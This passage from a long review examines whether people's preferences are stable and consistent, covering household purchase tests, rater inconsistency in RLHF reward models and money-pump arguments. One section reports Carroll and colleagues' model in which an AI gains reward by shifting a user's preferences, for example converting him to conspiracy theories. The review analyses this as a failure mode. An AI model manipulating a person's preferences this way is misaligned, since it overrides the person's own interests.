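Errors in the price data could account for all of the contradictions in the households' purchases. Echenique and colleagues knew the shelf price, but not always what a household with a coupon would have paid. They used the variation in coupon discounts, about 1.1 cents per unit, to estimate the error in their prices. With errors of that size, no household's contradictions were large enough to reject the hypothesis that it was maximizing a fixed utility function. The test rejected 5% of cases only when they assumed errors a fifth as large. But the test is lenient by construction, so these results show only that the purchases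 are compatible with stable preferences.

A household's purchase record can also be contradictory when people with different tastes take turns shopping, even if each person is consistent. One remedy is to study people who live alone. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* uses ten years of purchases by 1,193 single-person households.

Other data look worse for transitivity. Youmbi's *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) cites a 2018 finding by Cherchye and others that over 65% of consumers in a Spanish expenditure survey failed a test of transitivity. Youmbi's own analysis of British household spending rejects the hypothesis that the population is a mixture of people who each maximize a utility function. The data do fit a mixture of people described by Shafer's functions of two options, which allow circular preferences. However,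 the British survey interviews different households each year, so it cannot show that any particular person's preferences are circular.

### When the test cannot fail

Some records contain no contradictions because none were possible. Suppose prices stay the same and the woman's budget rises from €10 to €12. Whatever she buys with the full €12 would have been too expensive in the first week, so it cannot contradict her first purchase. A contradiction is possible only if each basket was affordable when she bought the other, which requires the two budget lines to cross. In household surveys, incomes usually vary much more than relative prices do, so the lines rarely cross and nearly every record is free of contradictions.

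To measure this, economists simulate shoppers who spend at random and count how many fail. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the budget lines crossed often and every simulated participant failed. In the supermarket data, Echenique and colleagues found that only three or four of 494 simulated households failed, about a hundredth of the number of real households that failed.

Surprisingly, real households look less rational than simulated ones that spend at random. This is probably because a simulated household spreads its money over so many brands that random differences between them largely cancel out. It spends roughly the same way every month, as a household with fixed and very even tastes would. Real households buy a few brands and switch between them. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random spending is a poor benchmark, but note that a better one is hard to choose because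 there are many ways of being irrational.

### Asking the same people again

Purchases reveal changes in preferences only indirectly. Researchers can also measure a person's attitudes to risk, waiting and other people's interests, and measure them again months or years later.

Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, reviewed earlier work of this kind and followed people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade. Answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable, but choices in experiments about risk, time and generosity were not. They found a correlation of about zero between people's risk aversion in one experiment and in a later one.

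Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) found a similar split. They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, and 109 of them returned after six months. A general factor based mainly on what people said about themselves was highly stable but only weakly related to their choices between gambles in the laboratory. A 2025 meta-analysis by Alexandra Bagaïni, Rui Mata and colleagues, covering more than half a million people, also found that self-reports are more stable than experimental choices. Different measures of risk preference agreed poorly with one another, which makes it doubtful that they measure the same thing.

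Although some studies find that experimental measures are unstable, *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports that two choice tasks gave reliable and "remarkably stable" estimates of people's attitudes to risk and delay. The estimates correlated well with the financial decisions people reported, but hardly at all with many of their other decisions.

Stable averages are weaker evidence of stable individual preferences. In *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016) followed a panel over three waves between 2013 and 2015 and found that the measures were very stable on average. But if half of a group is cautious and half is bold, and everyone switches, the average stays the same even though every individual's preference has changed.

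### Error or change

A low correlation between two measurements can mean that people changed or that the measurements were poor. Suppose a questionnaire score is a person's true attitude plus an independent random error, and the true attitude accounts for a share ρ of the variation in scores. If true attitudes on two dates have a correlation of s, the scores have a correlation of

r = ρ × s.

One retest gives the correlation r between the two sets of answers, but it cannot separate the questionnaire's reliability ρ from the stability s of people's attitudes. If r is 0.3 after a year, people may have kept exactly the same attitudes (s = 1) while the questionnaire measured them badly (ρ = 0.3), or the questionnaire may be perfect (ρ = 1) and the attitudes may have changed a great deal (s = 0.3).

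A second retest after a short interval, such as a day, can distinguish these cases because attitudes have little time to change. If the scores have a correlation of 0.4 after one day and 0.3 after a year, ρ is about 0.4 and s is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Most of the apparent instability is then error. Birnbaum's true-and-error model applies the same idea to questions asked twice in one session. The method fails if people remember their first answers, since this raises the one-day correlation and makes the later decline look like a change of attitude. If ρ is close to zero, the correlation will be near zero whether or not attitudes changed, so the results from Paraguay may reflect poor measurement.

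Even a real change in attitude need not be a change in the utility function. A farmer who loses a harvest may become more cautious because she is now poorer, while her utility for each level of wealth stays the same. To find out, researchers would need to measure her circumstances as well as her choices. (A later section covers how often people who rate AI outputs give the same rating twice.)

### Preferences that the AI can change

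In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a person whose preferences the AI itself can affect. Their model replaces the fixed reward function with one for each state of mind the person could be in. Each action by the AI can change both the world and the person's state of mind.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob dislikes being shown them, which is scored as −100. Once he believes them, he enjoys each further one, which is scored as +100. Bob would originally want the AI never to show him any, but after coming to believe them he would want it always to do so. In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike the life if he becomes one.

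Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Notion | What the AI maximizes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's reward, as the person judges it at that moment | It pays to convert Bob, who makes up for the first loss by the third step |
| Final reward | The whole history, as the person judges it at the end | It pays even more to convert him, since his early objections no longer count |
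| Initial reward | The whole history, as the person judged it at the start | It fixes his first preferences in place, and keeps the poet in a life he now dislikes |
| Natural shifts | Reward by the preferences he would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help him improve on those preferences, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided his preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Often the AI can do little or nothing |
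| Myopic reward | Only the next moment's reward | Clickbait still pays, and the AI cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | Reward by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone must decide which set that is |
| Unambiguous improvement | A policy that is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences he could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last notion resembles the status-quo rule for a set of utility functions, except that the functions belong to possible future versions of one man.

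The examples are small, and in the model the AI knows all the reward functions, so the examples prove that each notion can fail but do not show how often it would in practice. Learning more about Bob's preferences would not remove the problem, because the AI already knows both of his reward functions exactly.

The utility-equivalence definition would have to specify a date for Bob's utility function, as it would for the flat-hunter whose ranking differed between Monday and Thursday. It would also have to account for what caused the change. Suppose that instead of conspiracy theories, the AI introduces Bob to a sport that he dislikes at first and then comes to love. The numbers could be the same, but many people would welcome the result. Carroll and colleagues make this point with alternative stories and conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right notion.

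Two of the eight notions depend on how his preferences would have developed without the AI, which nobody can observe once he has used it. Repeated surveys can show when his answers changed, but to separate the AI's influence from other influences, researchers would need to compare him with similar people who never used it.

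## Ratings that people give to AI systems

AI companies collect people's preferences to train assistants on them. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A program called a reward model learns from many such choices to score any answer, and the company trains its assistant to produce answers that score highly. In current practice, this score is the closest thing to a utility function for an AI to match.

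### Turning comparisons into a reward

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(a rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the exponential error model from the first section with β set to 1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula.

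Suppose raters pick A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit these choices, and the formula then predicts that raters will pick A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no rewards fit all three results. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit moves the rewards closer together and predicts 61% for the first two pairs and 72% for A over C. If raters instead pick C over A 73% of the time, their preferences form a cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

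The formula also imposes completeness, because any two numbers can be compared. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the people who collect these data usually force raters to choose, so when two responses have equal rewards, a rater could be indifferent between them or unable to compare them.

### What the size of a reward measures

Training depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. A common objective is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, so a larger gap between two responses' rewards justifies a larger departure. But the gaps measure how consistently people choose one response over the other, which can be quite different from how much they care about the difference.

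In a hypothetical example, a rater compares three answers to a question about a medicine. A is correct, B is correct but has a spelling mistake, and C gives a dangerous dose in fluent prose. She almost always notices the spelling mistake, and picks A over B 99% of the time. She often overlooks the wrong dose, and picks B over C only 73% of the time. The formula gives A a reward of 5.6, B 1 and C 0, so the spelling mistake lowers the reward 4.6 times as much as the wrong dose does. An assistant that treated these rewards as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities would prefer a gamble between A and C to a certain B whenever the chance of A was more than 18%. Nobody asked the rater about gambles, and she would surely refuse one with such a high chance of a dangerous dose.

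The ratio of 4.6 also depends on an assumption about the noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a general model, in which each answer's score includes random noise and the rater picks the answer with the higher score, and shows that the Bradley–Terry formula follows only under specific assumptions about that noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead, the same choices imply that the spelling mistake lowers the score 3.8 times as much as the wrong dose.

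When raters choose carelessly, a reward model learns smaller differences between answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after reversing some of the raters' choices at random. Reversing about a sixth of the choices halved the average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers in a small model, and reversing about a third did so in a larger one. The formula implies roughly the same effect. With a true gap of 2, raters pick the better answer 88% of the time, and reversing 20% of their choices reduces that to 73%, which corresponds to a gap of 1. Two people with the same preferences, one careful and one distracted, would therefore get different utility functions. Developers may not notice, because they usually check how often a reward model predicts the preferred answer, and that rate fell by less than one percentage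 point when Wu reversed 10% of the choices.

### Asking the same rater twice

Most figures on the reliability of ratings compare different people. In 2022, when Anthropic released the comparisons that Wu later used, its researchers agreed with the raters 63% of the time. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the ratings in the same data 56.1% of the time. Neither figure shows how much of the disagreement is between people and how much comes from individuals rating inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that the most widely used datasets cannot separate the two, because the same person rarely rates the same answer twice.

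*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their ratings. Participants compared pairs of answers to prompts from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on information about the participant, and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Implied error rate |
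|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 15% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 29% |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 20% |

The last column applies the formula behind Birnbaum's true-and-error model, assuming that nobody's preferences changed in three days and that every mismatch was a reversal. Some mismatches may have been ties, in which case the error rates are too high. With only ten people, the overall figure of 68% could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. Still, tossing a coin would give 50%, and the slight preferences did little better than that. The researchers responded by building their reward model only on the "much better" judgements, 291 of the 821 they had kept for analysis. This leaves out the cases in which a person's preference is most in doubt.

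Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to nearly identical items in two datasets, both of which use a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people score AI answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, scores for prompts that differed only in wording were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time, though this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts.

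Scores can change even when preferences don't, since a rater who becomes stricter may take 20 points off everything and keep the same ranking. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency is not random noise that averages out, because the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Part of that difference may come from the scale, since a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is harder to answer their more general point that someone who picks one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, or may have no opinion and be following the wording. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns the same reward gap of 1.1 in both cases.

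Wu tested whether raters recognize their own choices. After picking the better of two answers, participants explained their choice on a page that displayed it. In 200 cases Wu displayed the rejected answer instead, and participants did not object in 91% of them. Wu concludes that people construct these preferences as they respond. However, the page showed only one answer, so participants may have forgotten which text they had picked, and might pick it again if they saw both.

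Raters can be consistent when the question is about the text itself. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's ratings of how similar two answers were stayed stable when they saw the same pair much later in the opposite order. Judging which answer is better may be harder than judging how similar they are, but no study has compared the two tasks with the same raters.

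### Ties

When raters can call a tie, they often do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgements (18%) were "about the same", even though the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), on research ideas generated by AI, reports only how often raters agreed. Two people gave the same verdict in 44% of comparisons and opposite verdicts in 10%. In the other 46%, one called a tie and the other did not.

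Unlike the forced-choice experiments described earlier, the five-point scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave people no way to say that they could not compare the options. It is therefore unknown how often people who rate AI answers cannot compare them.

An extension of the Bradley–Terry formula from 1970 puts ties on the same scale. *EigenBench* (2025) uses a version of it to rank AI models from their judgements of one another. In the simplest form, the chances that a judge picks A, picks B or calls a tie are proportional to

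e^r(A), e^r(B) and λe^((r(A) + r(B))/2),

where λ measures how readily she calls ties. If λ is 1, she calls a tie a third of the time when the rewards are equal and 24% of the time when they are 2 apart. The formula thus treats a tie as a sign that the answers are close in value. That would be wrong for a rater who cannot weigh a warm but vague answer against a cold but exact one.

### Circles in individual and pooled ratings

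To find out whether one rater's judgements form a circle, researchers need the same person to compare A with B, B with C and A with C, preferably more than once. No published study appears to have measured this for people rating AI answers. The recent figures come from language models that compare answers in place of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circles in the judgements of three such models at rates of 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3%. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found rates of 0.8% to 4.1%, with the circles concentrated in certain documents.

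These figures are not evidence about people, and a rate of circular preferences above zero does not show that the AI judges lack a ranking. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) calculates how many circular preferences a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula will produce through error alone, and finds that nearly all of them involve answers with similar rewards. A judge who assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to three answers will have circular preferences 13% of the time.

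Pooled ratings can form a cycle even if no rater makes an error. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters, here called Ana, Bea and Cem.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Bea | B | C | A |
| Cem | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The flat-hunter had the same mixture of rankings, but across three kinds of day instead of three people. If three raters each rank three answers at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in 1 of 18 cases. The Bradley–Terry formula gives all three answers the same reward, although no rater is indifferent between any two of them. An assistant that served only Ana could match her ranking exactly.

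*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward function can represent the majority's preferences when they form a circle. The paper assumes that each rater has a strict ranking, so its result concerns groups. A circle in pooled ratings is therefore not evidence that any one principal has circular preferences.

Consistent pooled ratings are equally uninformative about individual raters' preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing advertisements in AI answers, repeatedly split their judgements into random halves, and found that the halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. That would happen if 60% of raters always preferred one placement, and also if every rater preferred it 60% of the time.

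### Models without a single score

Some researchers have replaced the reward with a score for each pair of answers, like the two-argument functions that psychologists use for circular preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, A has the numbers (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), and the score of A against B is

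s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

which replaces r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the score is a₁ − b₁ and the old formula returns. If we place three answers at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, each one scores 0.87 against the next, so raters should prefer it 70% of the time.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary reward to this pair score, so that one answer can beat several others that beat one another in a cycle. Both teams tested how often their models identified the better answer in comparisons not used for training. The table shows the best result among the sizes they tried.

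| Benchmark | Underlying model | Single reward | Pair score | Reward plus pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.85% | 82.29% | – |
| RewardBench | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 90.56% | 91.90% | – |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

Only the first gain is large. With the Llama model, Huang and colleagues' combined version gained 0.85 percentage points, but removing minor parts of their design changed its score by up to a point, sometimes for the better. The gains need not come from circular preferences, since a more flexible formula can also fit ordinary rankings better. In one trained model that Huang and colleagues examined, the numbers in the circular part did not average to zero, although their theory requires it, and they acknowledge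 that this part may have learned some of the ordinary ranking. No single person compares three answers pair by pair in the benchmarks, so the results cannot show that anyone's preferences are circular.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their model on circular comparisons. It predicted 100% of them correctly, compared with between 50% and 63% for a single reward, which cannot represent a circle. But the researchers constructed the circles themselves, from a dataset in which an AI scored answers on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. The test therefore shows that the formula can represent circular preferences, but not whether any person has them.

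Other methods also train the assistant without a reward. They treat training as a game between two models and look for a model whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time against any opponent. If one answer beats all the others, the model learns to give it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. A model that always gave A would lose 70% of its comparisons with one that always gave C, but the mixture wins half its comparisons against any opponent.

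For Ana, Bea and Cem, the mixture is a compromise that gives each of them their favourite a third of the time. It resolves less for a single person with circular preferences, because she still has no best answer.

The evidence that these methods produce better assistants is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained one Llama assistant with a small pair-score model and another with a single reward. After three rounds of training, the first won 45.6% of its comparisons with a reference model and the second won 42.1%. But the first wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length it won only 36.1%, against 40.0% for the second. Huang and colleagues report a gain that remains after this correction, 52.2% against 48.8%, using their combined score and a modified training method. AI models judged all of these comparisons, so the win rates don't directly measure people's preferences.

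## Whether people treat their inconsistencies as mistakes

When Leonard Savage first considered Allais's lotteries, he picked the pair that no utility function fits. He then switched one of his choices and wrote, "I have corrected an error," the quotation that *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens with. Allais thought the original choices were sensible and the axiom they violated was wrong.

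If an AI serves someone who chooses as Savage first did, it needs to know whether she agrees with Savage that those choices are a mistake or with Allais that they are not. If she agrees with Savage, her utility function is the one that fits her corrected choices, and an AI that corrects her is finding out what she wants. If she agrees with Allais, the same correction replaces her preference with someone else's. Philosophers have tried to show which side she ought to take, and economists have asked people which side they take.

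### Paying to go round in a circle

The best-known argument that circular preferences are mistakes is the money pump. Suppose again that the flat-hunter prefers central to large, large to cheap and cheap to central. She has the central flat, and a letting agent makes her three offers:

1. She can swap the central flat for the cheap one for €10. She prefers the cheap one, so she pays.
2. She can swap the cheap flat for the large one for €10. She pays again.
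3. She can swap the large flat for the central one for €10. She pays a third time.

She is back in the central flat and has lost €30. The argument assumes each fee is small enough that she still prefers the new flat after paying it.

If refusing an offer ends the trading and she knows which offers are coming, she can protect herself. She knows she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her in the central flat. She prefers the cheap flat, so she refuses the second offer and stays there. She pays only once, for a flat she likes better than her original one, so by her own standards she loses nothing.

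In 2020 Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a version in which foresight itself causes the loss. With the flats, the woman can sign for the central flat with a €10 fee on Monday, or wait. On Tuesday she can sign for the large flat, or wait. On Wednesday she must choose between the cheap flat and the central one, with no fee for either. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take the cheap flat on Wednesday. On Tuesday she would therefore be choosing between the large flat and the cheap one, and would take the large one. On Monday she is therefore choosing between the central flat with a fee and the large flat, so she pays €10 to get the central flat, which she could have had without the fee on Wednesday.

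She could avoid the fee by resolving on Monday to wait, and then sticking to that plan on Wednesday by taking the central flat. Gustafsson rejects such plans in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), because he holds that rational choice depends only on the options still open. Even if that principle is rejected, the woman prefers the cheap flat on Wednesday, so following the plan means overriding one of the three preferences that form the circle. If she is willing to do that, she has in effect corrected the circle herself.

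Other critics deny that being exploitable is a sign of irrationality. Generous people are easy to exploit too, and few of us ever meet a trader who knows all our preferences. But nobody exploits the woman in the three-day version. She pays for something she could have had free, and she would rather have kept the money.

The money-pump argument requires a person's preferences to stay fixed. Jim's adviser always wants to meet near the building where she has just taught, so she might pay a little on Monday, Wednesday and Friday to move the meeting. By the end of the week the meeting could be back where it started, but she would have got something she wanted each time she paid. The argument therefore doesn't count against tastes that vary from day to day.

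### Giving up a job for one she cannot rank

The argument for completeness is harder to make. It uses the swaps described earlier, from L+ to T and then from T to L. The woman with two job offers cannot rank T against either version of the law job, so if an agency offers her the two swaps in turn, she may accept both and end up in a worse law job than the one she gave up.

The argument's weak point is that it shows only that this woman may make both trades. The flat-hunter wants each trade that leads to her loss, but this woman could turn down either of hers without acting against any preference. Gustafsson thinks her preferences must still be flawed, because they permit every step towards a sure loss.

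In 2023 Elliott Thornley proposed the simple defence of never taking an option worse than one you have already turned down. The woman can still leave law for teaching, but she must then refuse L because she gave up L+. The same year, Sami Petersen gave a formal rule of this kind and proved that it protects an agent with incomplete preferences from such losses. He also examined how far the rule would push the agent towards behaving as if her preferences were complete.

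Gustafsson's principle rules out this defence. Suppose a second teacher, who has never had a law job, also receives the offer of L. Both women have the same two options, so on his view the same choices must be rational for both, but Thornley's policy forbids only the first woman to accept.

The principle is less persuasive here than it was with the flats. To stick to her plan, the flat-hunter had to take a flat she liked less than the alternative. The teacher only has to keep a job she does not like less than the alternative, so the policy does not make her worse off by her own standards. Money pumps therefore give a person a good reason to treat circular preferences as a mistake, but a weak reason to treat incomparability as one.

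Thornley's policy would complicate an AI's task, however. Once the woman has given up L+, she will choose T over L every time. An assistant that learned only from these choices would wrongly infer that she ranks T above L. An assistant that acted for her would need a record of every offer she had declined.

### Showing people the axiom they broke

None of this shows what people think of their own inconsistencies. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants the Allais and Ellsberg problems, then showed them written arguments for and against their choices. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck, few participants changed their choices. But the arguments concerned one problem at a time, so participants couldn't say whether they accepted the axiom being tested as a general rule.

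Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, about six axioms. Diagrams illustrated the axioms, using coloured circles for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each axiom, participants could let the researchers apply it on their behalf or make the choice themselves. If a participant accepted transitivity, for instance, and then chose A over B and B over C, the researchers would choose A over C for her. About 85% of participants accepted each axiom.

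They then chose among lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Accepting an axiom did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, each participant saw every conflict between a rule she had accepted and the choices she had made. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The table shows what happened to the 468 conflicts. (Some rows add up to less than 100% because a few people did both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

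| Axiom | What it requires | Accepted the rule | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Her pick from three lotteries is still her pick when one of the others is removed | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If she picks A over B and B over C, she picks A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | She gives the same answer when asked again | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
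| Branch independence | Changing a part that two lotteries share does not change her choice (as in Allais's first problem) | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with a third does not change her choice | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | She picks a lottery that is at least as likely as its rival to pay more than any given sum | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | about 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |

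Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it once she understood the axiom and her own choices. By that standard, about half of the violations were mistaken choices. That share varies widely across axioms, though, and dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts.

Participants left half of the conflicts between their choices and dominance unresolved, even though dominance was the most popular rule and hardly anyone can want a lottery that is worse in every respect. Many of them probably did not see how the rule applied to their choices. People who kept an Allais-type violation may have missed the connection in the same way, so we cannot assume that they agreed with Allais.

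Some participants left conflicts unrevised because they were tired. In a version of the experiment where it cost $1 to reject a rule, participants accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unrevised at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Other participants may have wanted to keep a rule in general but make an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Itzhak Gilboa and others that this is a natural position and doesn't require changing either the rule or the choice.

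A participant who sees her circle as a mistake still has to decide which of the three choices to change. The researchers did not ask people to repair the same circle again later, so the experiment cannot show whether a repair reflects a lasting ranking or only the one that seemed best at the time.

### Pressure from the experimenter

Participants may also have revised their choices because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the field's two main approaches as involving some "education" or "preaching". One is Nielsen and Rehbeck's. The other, which Humphrey and Kruse use, is to confront people directly with their violations.

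Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to measure the pressure to agree with the experimenter by including the reverse of each axiom. The reverse of transitivity, for instance, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Anyone who agreed with whatever the experimenter proposed would have accepted these rules too, but only about 11% of participants accepted each one. Among participants who removed a conflict between a rule and their choices, 79% did so by changing their choices when the rule was a real axiom, compared with 36% when it was a reversed one. Slovic and Tversky's result also suggests that this pressure is limited, because their participants mostly kept their choices after reading an argument against them.

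For independence, the evidence is much weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people:

| What people did about a conflict (online) | Independence | Its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict | 40% | 41% |

More people accepted independence (75%) than its reverse (25%). But people who accepted either rule were equally willing to revise their choices to follow it, so these revisions cannot show that people regard violations of independence as errors.

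Noise alone could produce revisions at this rate. If a person reconsidering two conflicting choices switches each one independently and at random with a 20% chance, she will switch exactly one, and so remove the conflict, 32% of the time. Careless switching was less likely in the laboratory, where the original choices stood unless a participant actively changed them. Inviting people to revise choices that broke no rule would test for noise directly, but Nielsen and Rehbeck left this out to avoid tiring their participants.

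The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores were about evenly split, at 27% and 30%. If careful thought led people to Savage's view, we would expect the higher scorers to favor the axiom more than the lower scorers did.

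Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a preregistered replication, focused on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms. But they found evidence that people see violations as mistakes only for the independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, not for independence, branch independence, dominance or consistency. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out.

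Participants changed their choices in 79% of those conflicts, which is surprising. However, only seven conflicts involved the reversed version of the rule, which is far too few for a comparison.

Together, these experiments justify some correction of a principal's ranking, because many people who see that their choices are circular want to change them. They do not justify correcting her attitude to risk in the same way, because there is no good evidence that people who violate independence, the axiom that a cardinal utility depends on, think they have made a mistake.

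### Practice without instruction

Experimenters can avoid pressing people to obey an axiom by never mentioning it. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of two to four lotteries five times, with no feedback. Participants could decline to choose from a menu, but if that menu was selected for payment, they had to choose then and lost 50 pence or cents. The menus tested several axioms at once. To test independence, one pair of lotteries offered the same prizes as another pair at half the probabilities.

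| Share of participants in each round | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fitted a single ranking without ties | 34% | 57.5% |
| Choices fitted expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| Broke transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Broke independence | 32% | 25% |
| Declined to choose at least once | 16% | 15% |

People's choices became more consistent without anyone correcting them, and their average time per decision fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1. In the last round, 78.5% of participants came within one decision of a consistent ranking. Simulated participants who chose at random almost never did, so luck does not explain the consistency.

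After five rounds, the choices of more than two-fifths of participants still did not fit a ranking without ties, and those of three-fifths did not fit expected utility. Violations of independence fell less than violations of transitivity, and the fall in independence violations could be due to chance. The share of people who declined to choose hardly changed, as we would expect if some of them could not rank the lotteries and practice did not help. But they declined most often on the pair with the most awkward probabilities and the lowest payouts, so some may have been avoiding effort.

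Some of the switching between rounds may have been harmless, because someone who likes two lotteries equally makes no mistake by picking one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Dohmen and Gerasimou therefore treated every change of answer as a sign of a tie and checked whether a single ranking with ties fitted all 75 decisions. One did for 26% of participants, and 17% also fitted expected utility. More than half of that 26% passed only because the test allowed ties. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak had warned in 1959 that this method would find indifference almost everywhere. It also cannot distinguish a person who is indifferent from one who is torn.

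At the end, participants who had chosen differently from the same pair in the first and last rounds saw the pair again and said which lottery they now preferred. They did not learn which choice had come first. In 71% of cases they named their last choice, in 25.5% their first, and in 3.5% they said they did not know. In most cases, then, people stood by their later answer, as Savage did, though they may only have remembered it better.

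The results fit Plott's view that practice helps people discover their preferences, but they also fit the view that people settle on a ranking as they go and then repeat it. Birnbaum's student became more consistent with practice by settling into a circle, so repetition need not lead to a ranking. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, nobody's choices formed a strict circle throughout, but the researchers tested people on the same seven lotteries they had practised on. New lotteries in the last round would have shown whether participants had learned something about their taste for risk or only their answers to 15 questions.

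## Rebuilding one utility function from inconsistent choices

Many people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment wanted to repair a circle in their choices once they saw it, but the circle alone is not enough to identify which choice was the mistake. An assistant that must match a single utility function needs a rule for deciding which one it was. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules, and different rules can lead the assistant to recommend different options to the same person.

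Suppose the flat-hunter's preferences run in a circle, as before, and she can also say how strong each one is. She prefers the central flat (A) to the large one (B), and would switch only if B's rent fell by more than €300 a month. In the same terms, she prefers B to the cheap flat (C) by €200, and C to A by €100. If each flat had a fixed value to her, these differences would add up to zero around the circle, but they add up to €600.

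### Overruling as little as possible

The simplest repair is to choose the ranking that contradicts the least of what she said. With three flats, there are only six rankings to check.

| Ranking, best first | Judgements it overrules | Total strength overruled |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 2 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 3 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 3 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 4 |
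| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 5 |

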